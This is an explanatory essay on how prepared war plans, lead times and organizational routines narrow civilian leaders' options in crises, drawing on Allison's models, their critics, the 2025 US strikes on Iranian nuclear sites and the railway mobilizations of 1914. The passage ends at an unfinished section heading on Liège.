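# How military plans and standard procedures limit civilian leaders' options in crises

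## What is a war plan, and why do leaders depend on plans made before a crisis?

A war plan, or contingency plan, is a document that a military staff writes before a crisis. It assigns forces, tasks, movements and timing for a situation the staff can foresee, such as an attack on an ally or the closing of a strait. Where civilians control the armed forces, a president or prime minister decides whether to fight and for what purpose, but seldom designs the operation. In a crisis, these leaders mostly choose among actions that officers have already worked out and units have already practised.

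Leaders depend on plans made before a crisis partly because time is short. A president may have the legal power to order almost anything, but only two or three of those things could actually happen by the end of the week. Strictly speaking, an option is an action that a leader could order and that forces could carry out in the time available. Many ideas that come up in crisis meetings are not options because forces could not carry them out in time.

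### From an idea to a plan

The idea "bomb the site" leaves nearly everything open. A plan must first state what result would count as success, such as a wrecked building or a weapons programme that needs five years to recover, because the choice of forces depends on that objective. The planners then need units with a weapon that can reach the target and do enough damage to it. They have to get bombs, spare parts and ground crews to an airfield, and find the aircraft to carry them. They also need fuel on the ground and in airborne tankers. The aircraft that attack the air defences must arrive before the bombers, and the tankers must be in place before any aircraft runs low on fuel. The plan also settles who may release the weapons, who may call the mission off, what a pilot may do if someone fires at him, and whose permission the aircraft need to cross a third country.

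Planners use the term "course of action" for one worked-out way of reaching a stated objective, and a staff usually compares several. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines some of the criteria that US reviewers apply. A course of action is adequate if it can accomplish the mission and comply with the guidance the planners received. It is acceptable if it is proportional, worth the cost, consistent with the law of war, and militarily and politically supportable. It is feasible if the forces can do the job with the resources and time they have. "Bomb the site" has too little detail to be tested against any of these criteria.

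The US attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 suggests how long it can take to turn an idea for a strike into a plan. One target was Fordow, a site in the mountains about 60 miles south of Tehran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the history, which the U.S. Army published in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*. In 2009, an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in underground targets, saw photographs of a large construction project there. He was assigned to study it, a colleague joined him, and the two worked on it for 15 years. During that time, they realized that the United States had no weapon that could adequately strike the site, according to Caine's account in Deseret News (2025).

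So when the study began, bombing Fordow was not an option, and staff work alone could not have made it one. In other cases, the weapon and the units exist and only the plan is missing. A staff can write a missing plan in days or weeks, though perhaps badly, while a missing weapon can take years to develop. A leader who hears "we have no plan for that" needs to know whether the military lacks only a plan or also lacks the means to carry it out.

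Fordow was also the target of a preventive strike, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Strategists distinguish this from a preemptive attack, which is meant to head off an imminent one. *Striking First*, a RAND monograph by Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, examines both in US policy. The difference affects planning because a preventive attacker can often pick the date and spend years getting ready, while a preemptive attacker has only the time that the enemy's own preparations leave.

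### Option, order and execution

What people call "the decision to strike" has several stages. The leader first sees an option, usually in a short briefing that compresses a long document, and then gives an order that may adopt the option, trim it or attach conditions. Units then act, and most of what they do follows standard operating procedures, which are fixed rules for carrying out a recurring task without deciding afresh each time. The result can differ a good deal from what the leader first pictured.

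A president's order to stop ships at sea might fill a page, but it is unlikely to tell a captain what signal to send first, how long to wait for an answer, how close to come, or where to aim a warning shot. Naval procedure covers these details, and the captain has drilled it for years. By giving the order, the president in effect orders the details too, mostly without knowing them. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, based one of his three models of government on this point. In that model, organizations constrain what leaders can choose, and organizational routines shape how the choice is carried out.

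Forces can also fail to do what an order specifies. In late 1941 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded US forces in the Philippines, ordered his heavy bombers to a safer airfield. Many were still at their old base when Japanese aircraft attacked, some nine hours after the news of Pearl Harbor.

In the Iranian case, the order left room for quite different outcomes. In Iran Watch's transcript *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Hegseth said that US Central Command had struck Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan on President Trump's orders. Central Command is the combatant command for the Middle East, the headquarters that runs operations there and drafts the war plans for them. Hegseth said the strikes were meant to "destroy or severely degrade" Iran's nuclear program, and a degraded program would require different next steps from a destroyed one. Good Morning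 America reported that bombers dropped 14 massive ordnance penetrators, 30,000-pound bombs for buried targets, on two of the three sites. At a briefing on 26 June, reporters twice asked Hegseth about Iran's enriched uranium.

The strike did not settle the matter. In early 2026 the United States launched a larger operation against Iran, Epic Fury. In the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Hegseth, by then titled Secretary of War, described it as the most lethal aerial operation in history. Even when forces carry out an option as planned, much of the leader's problem can remain.

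### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an order to prepare an action and the moment when forces can carry it out. Suppose a president in a crisis has four possible actions and 13 days to act, after which nothing can undo what the rival has done. The table uses only invented numbers to show why lead time matters.

| Action (invented numbers) | Lead time | Latest order that still works | Available at the start? | Available after 5 days? | Available after 9 days? |
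|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 2 days | end of day 11 | yes | yes | yes |
| Naval blockade | 5 days | end of day 8 | yes | yes | no |
| Invasion | 12 days | end of day 1 | yes | no | no |
| Commando raid, rehearsed on a full-size model of the target | 21 days | 8 days before the crisis | no | no | no |

Leaders can take an action only if it can be made ready in the time left. If a president has 13 days to act and spends five of them in debate, eight days are left. An invasion that needs 12 days of preparation is then no longer possible if nobody has begun to prepare it. The president has not rejected the invasion, and possibly nobody in the room has noticed that it is no longer an option.

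Forces can start preparing before the president decides whether to use them, though, so the rule concerns *remaining* lead time. Suppose the president tells the invasion force on the first morning to get ready, but leaves open whether it will ever sail. After 5 days of debate, the force needs only 7 more days and 8 are left, so the invasion is still possible. Similarly, if the commandos had started rehearsing for the raid 8 days before the crisis, they would have needed 13 more days on the first morning, which is exactly what the crisis allows. Much of the value of a peacetime plan comes from getting work done before a crisis begins.

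A president may be unable to prepare every option at once, because the options compete for the same ships, aircraft and crews. Suppose the invasion needs the country's whole fleet of transport aircraft for 12 days, and the air strike needs the same fleet for 2 days to carry bombs and ground crews forward. Together they need 14 days, and the crisis allows 13. If the president starts preparing the invasion at once and diverts the fleet to the strike on day 3, the invasion force cannot be ready before day 14. If the fleet finishes the invasion preparations first, the strike will not be ready until day 14. The table shows both options as available on the first morning, and either one is, but the president cannot have both in time, which is not apparent from a list that gives only lead times.

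In a real crisis, the lead times are estimates, mostly from the organizations that would do the work, and the deadline is often a guess too. That guess would be especially poor if a leader feared that a rival was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts across a wide range of tasks, because there is no agreed test for AGI. Advisers could read the same intelligence reports and disagree about whether the leader had a year left or no time at all.

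Early work on Fordow shortened the final preparations for the strike. Caine said the operation went from strategic planning to execution "in just a matter of weeks", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. That is compatible with the 15 years he cited, because only weeks of preparation remained in 2025 after years spent understanding the target and getting a weapon for it. Both figures come from an officer presenting a success to the press, so they give only a rough comparison. Even so, a president who first asked about the site in the spring of 2025, with none of that work done, would not have had the strike as an option in June.

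### Why armies plan ahead

Small units routinely improvise without a plan, but a large force mostly cannot. The first difficulty is size. Moving a division means moving perhaps 15,000 people with their vehicles, food, fuel and ammunition, and a road or port that is full of one unit is closed to the next. Someone has to set the order in which units move, and changing one unit's place in that order shifts everything behind it.

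Mobilization depends most heavily on advance planning. It means calling up reservists and bringing an army to war strength. In the European armies of 1914, it was followed by concentration, the movement of troops by rail to the frontier. Large numbers of civilians have to leave work, reach the right depot, find a rifle and a uniform waiting there, and join a unit that expects them. This can happen quickly only if somebody has planned it beforehand and the reservists already know where to report.

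Shared procedures also let strangers work together. A bomber crew and a tanker crew who have never met can find each other in the dark, at the right height and speed, because both learned the same procedure. The military standardizes its vocabulary too, so that a word in an order means the same thing to the people who write it and the people who act on it. The Pentagon's dictionary holds more than 2,500 terms of military doctrine, and a separate repository holds more than 25,000 terms of policy.

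Training also depends on planning, because a crew can practise only what somebody has specified. Crews can act quickly in a crisis largely because they have practised and because people settled disagreements about routes, fuel and permissions months earlier, when a mistake did little harm.

Standard procedures create most of leaders' options as well as limiting them. An organization's repertoire is the set of actions it currently has the training, equipment and authority to take, and without routines that set would be almost empty. In late 1950 China's leaders could consider sending troops into Korea because they had soldiers within reach of the border who knew how to march, fight and supply themselves as an army. If they had commanded only brave but untrained men with rifles, they would hardly have considered it.

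Drills limit leaders' options for the same reason they are useful. Each is designed for a standard situation, and over many such situations it works better than thinking afresh each time. But a particular crisis may be unlike any of them, and crews cannot relearn in a week what took them a year to learn. The updated edition of *Essence of Decision*, by Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow, describes procedures both as something organizations develop for efficiency and as a source of trouble in unfamiliar cases.

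Much of what planning produces, such as stocks of fuel, surveyed airfields, trained crews and a neighbour's permission to fly over, stays useful even when the plan turns out to be wrong. Soldiers often remark that plans rarely survive contact with the enemy, which is a fair objection to trusting the written plan but a weaker one to preparing.

What a leader can do with a plan in a crisis depends on how much of it has to change. Forces can usually make small changes, such as attacking fewer targets, starting later or taking a different route. An action between two rehearsed ones is harder to arrange. It may sound more moderate than either, and so easier to arrange, but if no unit has practised it, the full lead time starts again from the day the leader requests it.

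## How do organizations narrow the options that reach a leader?

Before a president sees a list of options, officials in several departments have divided up the problem, described it and dropped most of the possible responses. They are mostly following the routines of their jobs and rarely intend to deceive anyone. The best-known account of this process is Allison's organizational process model, which he called Model II.

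Allison proposed Model II as a rival to Model I, which treats a country as a single person who has goals, compares the alternatives and picks the best one. An analyst using Model I explains the Soviet missiles in Cuba by finding a purpose they would have served. An analyst using Model II asks which organizations acted and what their people already knew how to do. Model III explains decisions as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things, and none of them may have intended the outcome. Allison illustrated the three models with a chess game. Someone who saw only the moves on a screen would assume that one player was making them. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of groups was making the moves, with each group moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players were haggling over every move.

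### How a problem becomes a short list

Governments divide problems among departments because nobody could attend to all of them. In the United States, diplomacy belongs to the State Department, defence to the Pentagon and intelligence largely to the CIA. Each department needs some freedom to run its field, so its own staff decide much of what it does. But a serious crisis involves several fields at once. If an option combines a private offer from an ambassador with a naval movement on the same morning, neither department is responsible for the whole of it, so neither would naturally draft it.

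People in each organization also come to share its priorities. Allison's example was the US Air Force, whose officers rose through years of service to its mission, trained as flyers, worked with other Air Force people and heard a lot about aircraft. Friends in Congress reinforced their views. Allison thought such a service would predictably keep looking for new manned bombers, and its members could do so sincerely.

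An organization's goals are mostly to avoid certain outcomes. For the Air Force, Allison's list of these includes a smaller share of the military budget, obsolete equipment and the loss of missions to other services. President Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4 percent but lowered the service's share of the military budget, and the Air Force's outburst puzzled civilians who had looked only at the increase. A staff with these concerns is unlikely to volunteer an option that gives the main job to another service.

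Allison expected officials to take conflicting goals one at a time rather than weigh them against each other. The office handling a problem applies the concerns it finds most important, and the next problem goes to another office with other concerns. One office might write a strike plan to destroy every target, and months later another might write a paper on how to keep a war from spreading. Both could do good work without anyone considering how many targets to leave alone to reduce the risk of a wider war.

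The options an organization can offer a leader depend on its repertoire of "programs", Allison's term for rehearsed sets of procedures that each produce one specific action. Similarly, a quarterback in American football calls a play that everyone has practised, because eleven players cannot each do what they think best and he has no time to explain a new manoeuvre. Allison thought that an organization's repertoire is always small. The more people an action involves, the more the repertoire determines what happens.

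According to Allison, planners reduce the number of surprises they might face instead of estimating how probable various futures are. They agree with other agencies on budget shares and areas of responsibility, and they make alliances abroad. For the uncertainty that remains, they choose a few standard scenarios to prepare for. The Tactical Air Command, the Air Force's headquarters for fighters and similar aircraft, kept preparing for combat with enemy planes while soldiers in Vietnam needed air support against ground troops.

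When a crisis matches none of the scenarios the staff has planned for, the staff has to look for a new option, and it starts with ones close to its existing plans. If it has a plan for a large air attack and is told to find something smaller, it will probably begin by removing targets from that plan. It may never consider an action that another agency would carry out.

Routine can narrow a president's list of options without anyone intending it, but some narrowing is deliberate. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point to a passage in Allison's 1971 book about officials who offer a leader one real alternative between two extremes. This is manipulation, closer to the political bargaining of Allison's Model III than to routine. A president who wants a longer list may be able to overcome the effects of routine by allowing more time and making a clearer request, but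 officers who dislike an option can keep finding fault with it.

### The claim and its predictions

Allison's central claim is that the routines organizations already have for using their existing forces "constitute the range of effective choice" open to leaders. Leaders can make small changes to an action and combine the work of several organizations, but most of what happens follows from routines set before the crisis. He adds that leaders do not always realize how few options they have.

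The weak version of the claim, that leaders cannot use forces that do not exist, is close to true by definition. The strong version is that organizations have settled so much beforehand that the leader's own choice is almost always, in Allison's word, "anti-climactic". Showing that a leader had few options does not prove the strong version. Allison wrote that the Russian tsar in 1914 could order only full mobilization or none. Even if he was right, a great deal depended on which one the tsar chose.

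Allison's simplest prediction is that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. He illustrated it with Pearl Harbor, using Roberta Wohlstetter's history. By 7 December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their codes. A competent commander with this information would have moved the fleet out of the harbour, flown patrols around the island, staffed the emergency warning centre and notified the Army. The Navy took none of these steps and did the same things on 7 December as on the 6th.

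He also expected organizations to change their budgets in small steps, continue programs after the costs exceed the benefits, and put new resources into existing work. In March 1940, General George Marshall asked for a branch of Army intelligence that would evaluate information. By the end of 1941 the intelligence staff had grown, but it still worked almost entirely on guarding against subversion.

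Allison's predictions about how organizations carry out orders are the most useful ones for a leader choosing among options. He expected each organization to do its part of an order in the way it already knew, and he thought that a project requiring several organizations to act together with great precision would probably fail. An option can therefore look workable because each department reports that it can do its share, yet fail because the departments don't coordinate well enough.

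These are only tendencies. Allison compared them to the statement that solids expand when heated, which is true of some solids and false of others. He also allowed that organizations can change sharply, usually after a major crisis. In a note to the 1969 article, he described his accounts of the missile crisis as meant more to generate hypotheses than to test them, so they cannot count as a successful test of the model.

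### Where the model came from

Allison took most of these ideas from three scholars of organizations, Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert. Simon started from bounded rationality, the idea that nobody can list every alternative, foresee the consequences of each and compare them all, so people rely on rules of thumb and settle for an answer that is good enough. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon applied this idea to people working together. Cyert and March then described how business firms make decisions. In their account, managers rarely resolve conflicts among goals and instead attend to one goal at a time. When something goes wrong, they look for a solution close to the old one. Allison applied this description to government.

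He admitted that few people had studied government agencies in this way, and that the agencies' work is less routine and harder to measure than a firm's. War planning may be the hardest case. A shop that sets a bad price sees its sales fall within weeks, but an army may use a war plan once in a generation or never, so its staff can keep improving the plan for decades without learning that it is the wrong one.

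Simon thought well of routines. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he argued that habit frees people's attention for whatever is new in a situation, and that organizations let people come much closer to rationality than they could alone. Bendor and Hammond trace his disagreement with Allison to their different starting points. Organizations look impressive compared with Simon's starting point, an isolated person of limited ability, but clumsy compared with Allison's, the perfectly rational actor of Model I.

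### When a rigid plan can lead to war

Having few options is only an inconvenience in most crises, but the political scientist Jack Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, examines how it can help to cause a war. He argues that a rigid plan has this effect only if it is wrong for the situation and leaders either do not know this or cannot change it in time.

A military plan does harm only when it is wrong for the crisis, too rigid to adapt, and leaders learn of the problem late. A rigid plan that suits the crisis does no harm. If the plan is wrong but flexible, officers can adapt it. Leaders who learn of the problem early can order a different plan, or conduct their diplomacy so that they never need the existing one.

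Ignorance and lack of time lead to war in different ways. Suppose a president believes the army can call up a few divisions as a warning, and publicly threatens to do so. The staff then explains that it can call up only the whole army. The president now has to back down in public or order a measure that the rival will read as preparation for war. This can happen only if the president makes the threat before asking and no officer speaks up, so one frank briefing beforehand would prevent it. Both conditions are plausible, since Allison observed that political leaders do not normally examine detailed war plans.

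The briefing would not help a president who already understands the plan but has no time to replace it. If the staff needs 20 days to work out a partial call-up and the crisis will last 10, the president must choose between the full plan and doing nothing. War follows only if the president also judges that doing nothing is worse.

Troops who move to the frontier under an ordinary procedure may look like the start of an attack, and the rival may respond by setting its own plan in motion. It will do so only if its leaders notice the movement and either misread it or fear they would lose too much by waiting to check. Such fears are more reasonable when both sides' plans depend on speed, which also gives officers an honest reason to ask for an order to act while diplomats are still talking.

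### Are organizations as predictable as Allison thought?

Bendor and Hammond accept that people in organizations often use simple rules. They deny that simple rules must lead to simple, predictable behaviour. One of their examples is a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before:

next x = k × x × (1 − x)

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and k is a constant between 0 and 4. With k = 3.7 and a first value of 0.4, the next four values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.8605 and 0.4441, and the series never settles down. An outsider would probably think the numbers were random.

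In another example, an official can use method x or method y and becomes more likely to repeat whichever has just worked. Method x works 80 percent of the time and y works 60 percent, so someone who knew these figures would always use x. If the official learns equally fast from success and failure, the long-run share of x is (1 − 0.6) / [(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6)], or two-thirds. The official still uses the worse method a third of the time, and an observer cannot predict when.

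Large agencies also have many rules, some of which conflict. Judges are supposed to follow legal rules, yet someone who knows all the rules may be unable to predict which one a judge will apply. Bendor and Hammond object that, logically, an agency need not behave tomorrow as it does today, even if every soldier and clerk follows a rule. They do not claim that any real agency uses the formulas above.

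They also argue that Allison's chess comparison undermines his case, since six kinds of pieces with fixed moves allow a practically endless number of games. But a rook can't move diagonally in any game. Similarly, an organization may behave in ways that nobody could forecast and still be unable to do what the president wants. The criticism therefore weakens Allison's forecasts much more than his claim about limits. It also suggests that presidents may be able to combine familiar actions in an unfamiliar way, if they have enough lead time.

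Organizations can also do better than their individual members. People can work on different parts of a problem at once, and each can become expert in one part. Managers can also assign several teams to the same task, as the US Navy did for a key component of its Polaris missile. If n teams work independently and each has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, that is 87.5 percent. A president could do the same by asking two or three staffs for options separately. But the formula applies only if the teams are independent, and officers who went to the same schools and prepared for the same scenarios are likely to miss the same things.

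### Can a president simply ask for something else?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that accounts like Allison's excuse presidents too easily. In passages that Bendor and Hammond quote, he argued that the president chooses most of the important officials, sets the rules, and can make the bureaucracy present alternatives on any issue he gives time to. He also argued that officials are wary of angering the president even on issues he gives no time to. If Krasner is right, a short list of options often means that the president did not ask for more or was content with what he got.

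Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl, who tested several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates. He found that infighting among agencies flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

But leaders have limited attention, and a crisis may be too late to start giving it to an organization. Allison also doubted that attention is enough. He wrote that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organizations, and quoted Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ends up just as it was before. Krasner's argument is stronger for the years before a crisis, when a president can ask which options are missing and appoint people who will supply them.

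Officials sometimes fail to carry out an order for political reasons rather than because of a routine. US missiles stayed in Turkey before the missile crisis despite Kennedy's instructions to remove them, and Allison used the episode to support Model II, which explains government actions by organizational routines. *The Two Faces of American Power* (2009) attributes the delay to politics instead. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and later his undersecretary, George Ball, shelved the instructions after the Turkish foreign minister and ambassador warned against a withdrawal, and no State Department procedure requires diplomats to obey a foreign government over their own president.

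In *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), David Welch compared the propositions of Models II and III with the evidence then available and reached the broader conclusion that neither model had lived up to its promise. Part of the problem is that almost no single case can refute a proposition that holds only "other things being equal." A defender of Model II could reply that tendencies show up only over many cases, and that a crisis with the president's full attention is a poor place to look for routine. But Allison chose the missile crisis because a small group deciding in extreme danger ought to suit Model I best, and he claimed to find routines at work even there. Anyone who sets the crisis aside as unrepresentative gives up that claim, which is much of the reason the model matters to leaders in a crisis.

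Allison and Philip Zelikow rewrote much of *Essence of Decision* for the 1999 edition, drawing on Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings. They made Model I more sophisticated and renamed Model II the "organizational behavior" model. In Model II, they gave more weight to an organization's culture and to the way organizations create capabilities that leaders would otherwise lack. These changes answer part of Bendor and Hammond's complaint, but they also make Model II harder to refute, because it now covers organizations that widen a leader's choices as well as those that narrow them.

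### Telling a constraint from a preference

When a leader does exactly what the plan provides for, the plan may have left no alternative, or the leader may have wanted that action all along. In the invented cases below, each leader considers a limited strike, a full attack and doing nothing, but the military has prepared only the full attack.

| Leader | Order of preference | Choice if all three were possible | Actual choice | Effect of the missing option |
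|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | limited strike, full attack, nothing | limited strike | full attack | a larger war |
| B | full attack, limited strike, nothing | full attack | full attack | none |
| C | limited strike, nothing, full attack | limited strike | nothing | no attack at all |

Leaders A and B act in the same way, but the plan changed only A's decision. Leader C does nothing, so historians who study only wars will tend to miss crises like this one, in which a rigid plan kept the peace.

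The best evidence of whether a plan constrained a leader or matched the leader's preference is what the leader wanted before hearing the available options. Notes made at the time may show that the leader asked for a limited strike and was then told it could not be done, which suggests a constraint. A preference is more likely if the leader had settled on a full attack before any officer described the plan. Leaders who resist the answer, by questioning the estimate or calling in other experts, give better evidence of a constraint than leaders who express regret but accept it. Dropping the plan as soon as someone offers another option is also evidence of a constraint.

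Historians can also compare decisions to judge whether a plan limited a leader. If two leaders inherit the same plan in similar crises, and one uses it while the other refuses, the plan cannot explain the difference. If one leader acts differently once a new option exists, while the aims and the danger stay roughly the same, the old list of options probably mattered. Historians can then check whether the missing option was impossible at the time. If the same forces did something very similar a month later with no new preparation, the officers' estimate of what was possible may have limited the leader more than the forces did.

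When a leader never asks for a limited strike, it is hard to tell whether he doesn't want one or learned years ago that the military would say no. Later testimony doesn't help much, because leaders who started a disastrous war have reason to say that the plan forced them into it, and officers have reason to say that they only supplied what the politicians wanted.

A fair test also needs a good version of Model I as the rival explanation. Bendor and Hammond complain that Allison's version neglects uncertainty and the other side's reactions. They give an example in which apparent carelessness could be strategic. If the United States inspects Cuba intensively, the Soviet Union does better not to send missiles. But if no missiles are coming, the Americans would rather not spend resources on inspecting, and once they inspect less, the Soviet Union has a reason to send missiles. No fixed pair of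 choices is stable, so each side does best to make its choices unpredictable. An analyst who sees only a gap in surveillance therefore cannot tell whether it came from a routine or from a calculation like this one.

Sometimes leaders help shape the plans that later limit them. A president might approve a plan for a single large attack because it is cheaper to prepare, then find in a crisis five years later that no plan for a smaller attack exists. The president's earlier preference has become a real constraint. To judge such a case, historians need to establish when the smaller option was dropped and who could still have kept it.

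## What did the mobilization plans of 1914 allow and rule out?

In the last days of July 1914, leaders in several capitals asked their armies to scale back or change their prepared plans. The Russian Tsar wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole German army east instead of west. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff wanted to turn an army around after its first trains had left. Each met a technical objection, mostly about railways. The strength of these objections depends on how the armies travelled.

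### How an army moved by rail

Austria-Hungary planned to expand its forces from 415,000 men to two million in case of war, according to Lein's *A Train Ride to Disaster*. *Germany Military Railways At War* describes how the railways first took reservists and horses to the depots, and also carried stores for the fortresses and coal for the navy. They then carried complete regiments, with their guns and wagons, to concentrate the army.

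The German General Staff revised its military timetable every year. The standard train had 110 axles, or about 55 two-axle cars, and each car held up to 40 men or eight horses, according to *Railroads Mobilization*. Germany's opening campaign in the west involved three million men and 600,000 horses, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. At full capacity, the men would have filled 75,000 cars and the horses another 75,000.

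| Army | Men | Planned trains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, to the depots | 2.07 million | 20,800 | busiest on days 3 to 5 |
| Germany, to the frontier | about 3 million | about 11,000 | evening of day 5 to day 14 |
| France, whole mobilization | 3.78 million | 10,000 | 17 days |
| Austria-Hungary, whole deployment | 1.5 million | up to 153 a day towards Russia, 112 a day towards Serbia | units ready on days 15 to 18 |

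The German timings come from *Railroads During Mobilization*. Ham's *War by train timetable* also gives the German total of 20,800 trains, along with the French total. Weapons and Warfare puts the German total at 11,000. The two German totals probably count different stages, and the table treats them that way. *1914 French mobilization* gives the French numbers of men and days. The Austro-Hungarian figures come from the historian Manfried Rauchensteiner (2014), in Austria-Forum's *The First World War*.

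The Germans had 13 double-track lines for the move west and planned to run 660 trains a day. *Railroads During Mobilization* gives 660 as the figure for each line, but that would mean a train roughly every two minutes, so it must be the total. An even spread would put about 51 trains a day on each line, or one every 28 minutes. If such a line closes for six hours, about 13 loaded trains back up behind the blockage and fill the stations where other trains were supposed to stop for food and water.

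Austria-Hungary's trains were expected to travel at about 25 kilometres an hour because most carriages lacked continuous brakes. Rauchensteiner explains that drivers had to hold back the trains that could go faster, since a fast train would have upset the timetable for the others. In early 1914 the staff moved the unloading areas in Galicia, the province facing Russia, further from the border. Some of the smaller stations there had platforms too short for a 50-carriage train, so crews would have to shunt each train back and forth to empty it.

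A staff could cancel a movement before it began by not sending the telegrams. It could also hold troops near their barracks, though this caused some delay. Sending them somewhere new was much harder, because the new route needed free track, empty carriages, and unloading stations and supplies at the far end, and other units might already be scheduled to use all of these.

### Russia: mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone

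Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted to warn Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany. On 24 July he asked General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had become chief of the general staff that spring, about mobilizing only the military districts of Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. This would call up 13 army corps but leave out the Warsaw district, which bordered Germany. Yanushkevich did not object, and the Tsar approved the idea in principle the next day.

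General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the staff's mobilization section, objected. His section had plans for mobilizing the whole army but none for mobilizing these four districts alone. The Warsaw district also bordered Austria-Hungary, so leaving it out would weaken the campaign that Sazonov was threatening. Above all, Dobrorolsky and his colleagues feared that Germany would support its ally a few days later. Russia would then have to start a general mobilization while many of its trains and reservists were already following a different plan, and it would have too few troops ready in Poland and along the East Prussian border. Russia had also promised France that it would field 700,000 to 800,000 men in a war with Germany, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

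The government did have a lesser measure, regulations for a "period preparatory to war", and it began to apply them at once. The historians Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning found that these measures stopped short of mobilization. On 24 and 25 July, nobody ordered units towards the frontier or moved them there by rail. Tarasov (2023) reports their findings in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as Provocation"), a study of how historians have used Dobrorolsky's memoirs.

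When Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Sazonov announced that Russia would mobilize the four districts. By then Yanushkevich had adopted his subordinate's view. The next morning the Tsar signed two decrees, one for partial and one for general mobilization, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. Dobrorolsky then had to get ministers' signatures for the general one. According to Tarasov's summary of his account, the interior minister was praying fervently in his office, and the navy minister could hardly believe what he was reading and said the fleet was in no position to fight Germany.

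During the day, the Tsar agreed to general mobilization. That evening, Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg with the orders ready to send when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him. The Tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and changed his mind. Around midnight, the staff sent the order for partial mobilization instead.

Sazonov and the generals spent the morning of 30 July trying to get the Tsar to restore the order for general mobilization. He refused to discuss it with the generals by telephone, but received Sazonov at Peterhof that afternoon and gave way after about an hour. According to the foreign ministry's diary, Yanushkevich had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation. The first day of general mobilization was 31 July.

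The American historian Sean McMeekin, relying partly on Dobrorolsky, calls a Russian mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone technically impossible without the Warsaw railway hub. But in the version of his memoirs that appeared in 1929, Dobrorolsky said that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. He feared a logistical catastrophe if a general mobilization had to follow, and he thought a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary was the most likely outcome because they were such close allies.

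An accurate answer to Sazonov would have been "yes, if Germany stays out." That is a judgement about German policy as much as about trains, and a foreign minister was at least as well placed as a general to make it. The generals had a reasonable case, since being wrong could have left Poland open to invasion. Still, if they had said it was possible and explained the risk, instead of calling it impossible, they would have left the choice with the Tsar.

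The events of 30 July are weak evidence for or against the generals' fear of a breakdown. No breakdown followed, but partial mobilization had been in force for less than a day when general mobilization replaced it, and a week would have been a much harder test.

Dobrorolsky's account is also hard to rely on. He wrote it in exile after the war, when writers in several countries were arguing about who was to blame, and Tarasov thinks he exaggerated his own foresight. Writing about the decisions of 24 and 25 July, he used an impersonal, fatalistic Russian phrase meaning that war was already a foregone conclusion. English-speaking historians mostly worked from the French and German translations, which put it closer to "a matter already decided." That wording suggests that the ministers had chosen war, which the Russian does not.

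### Germany: sending the army east

The Kaiser signed Germany's mobilization order at about five in the afternoon on 1 August. In the text, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, he ordered the army and navy to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and set 2 August as the first day of mobilization. The order did not specify an enemy or a front. By then the General Staff had only one current plan for deploying the army, which sent seven of the eight German armies west.

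Until April 1913, the German General Staff also updated a plan each year to send most of the army east against Russia. Its chief, General Helmuth von Moltke, dropped the plan because he thought France was very unlikely to stay out of a war between Germany and Russia, and because each plan needed a new timetable every year. This was a reasonable way to save work, but it meant that in August 1914 a politician who wanted to fight only Russia would find a plan that was 16 months out of date, written for a smaller army and an older railway network.

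Soon after the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that the whole army should simply march east instead.

Moltke refused. By his own account, he said that deploying an army of a million men or more had taken a full year of hard work to prepare and could not be improvised. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disordered crowd of armed men without supplies instead of an army ready for battle. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given a different answer. But the Kaiser had no other staff to ask that evening. He was supreme commander in law, but 1914-1918-Online notes that in practice he had delegated the job to the chief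 of the General Staff.

The Kaiser and Moltke settled on a compromise. The army would concentrate in the west as planned, and Moltke could then send strong forces east if France stayed neutral. The Kaiser also stopped the 16th Division, at Trier, from entering Luxembourg, whose railways the western plan depended on. He had an aide telephone the division directly, and Moltke, badly shaken, refused to sign the written order. Late that night a telegram from King George V showed that the British offer had been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August.

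Most of these words come from Moltke's own account, which he wrote that November, after he had lost the Battle of the Marne and his command. He had reason to present himself as having held firm under pressure. Notes by others who were present support the outline of the quarrel, though not every phrase.

#### Why Liège could not wait

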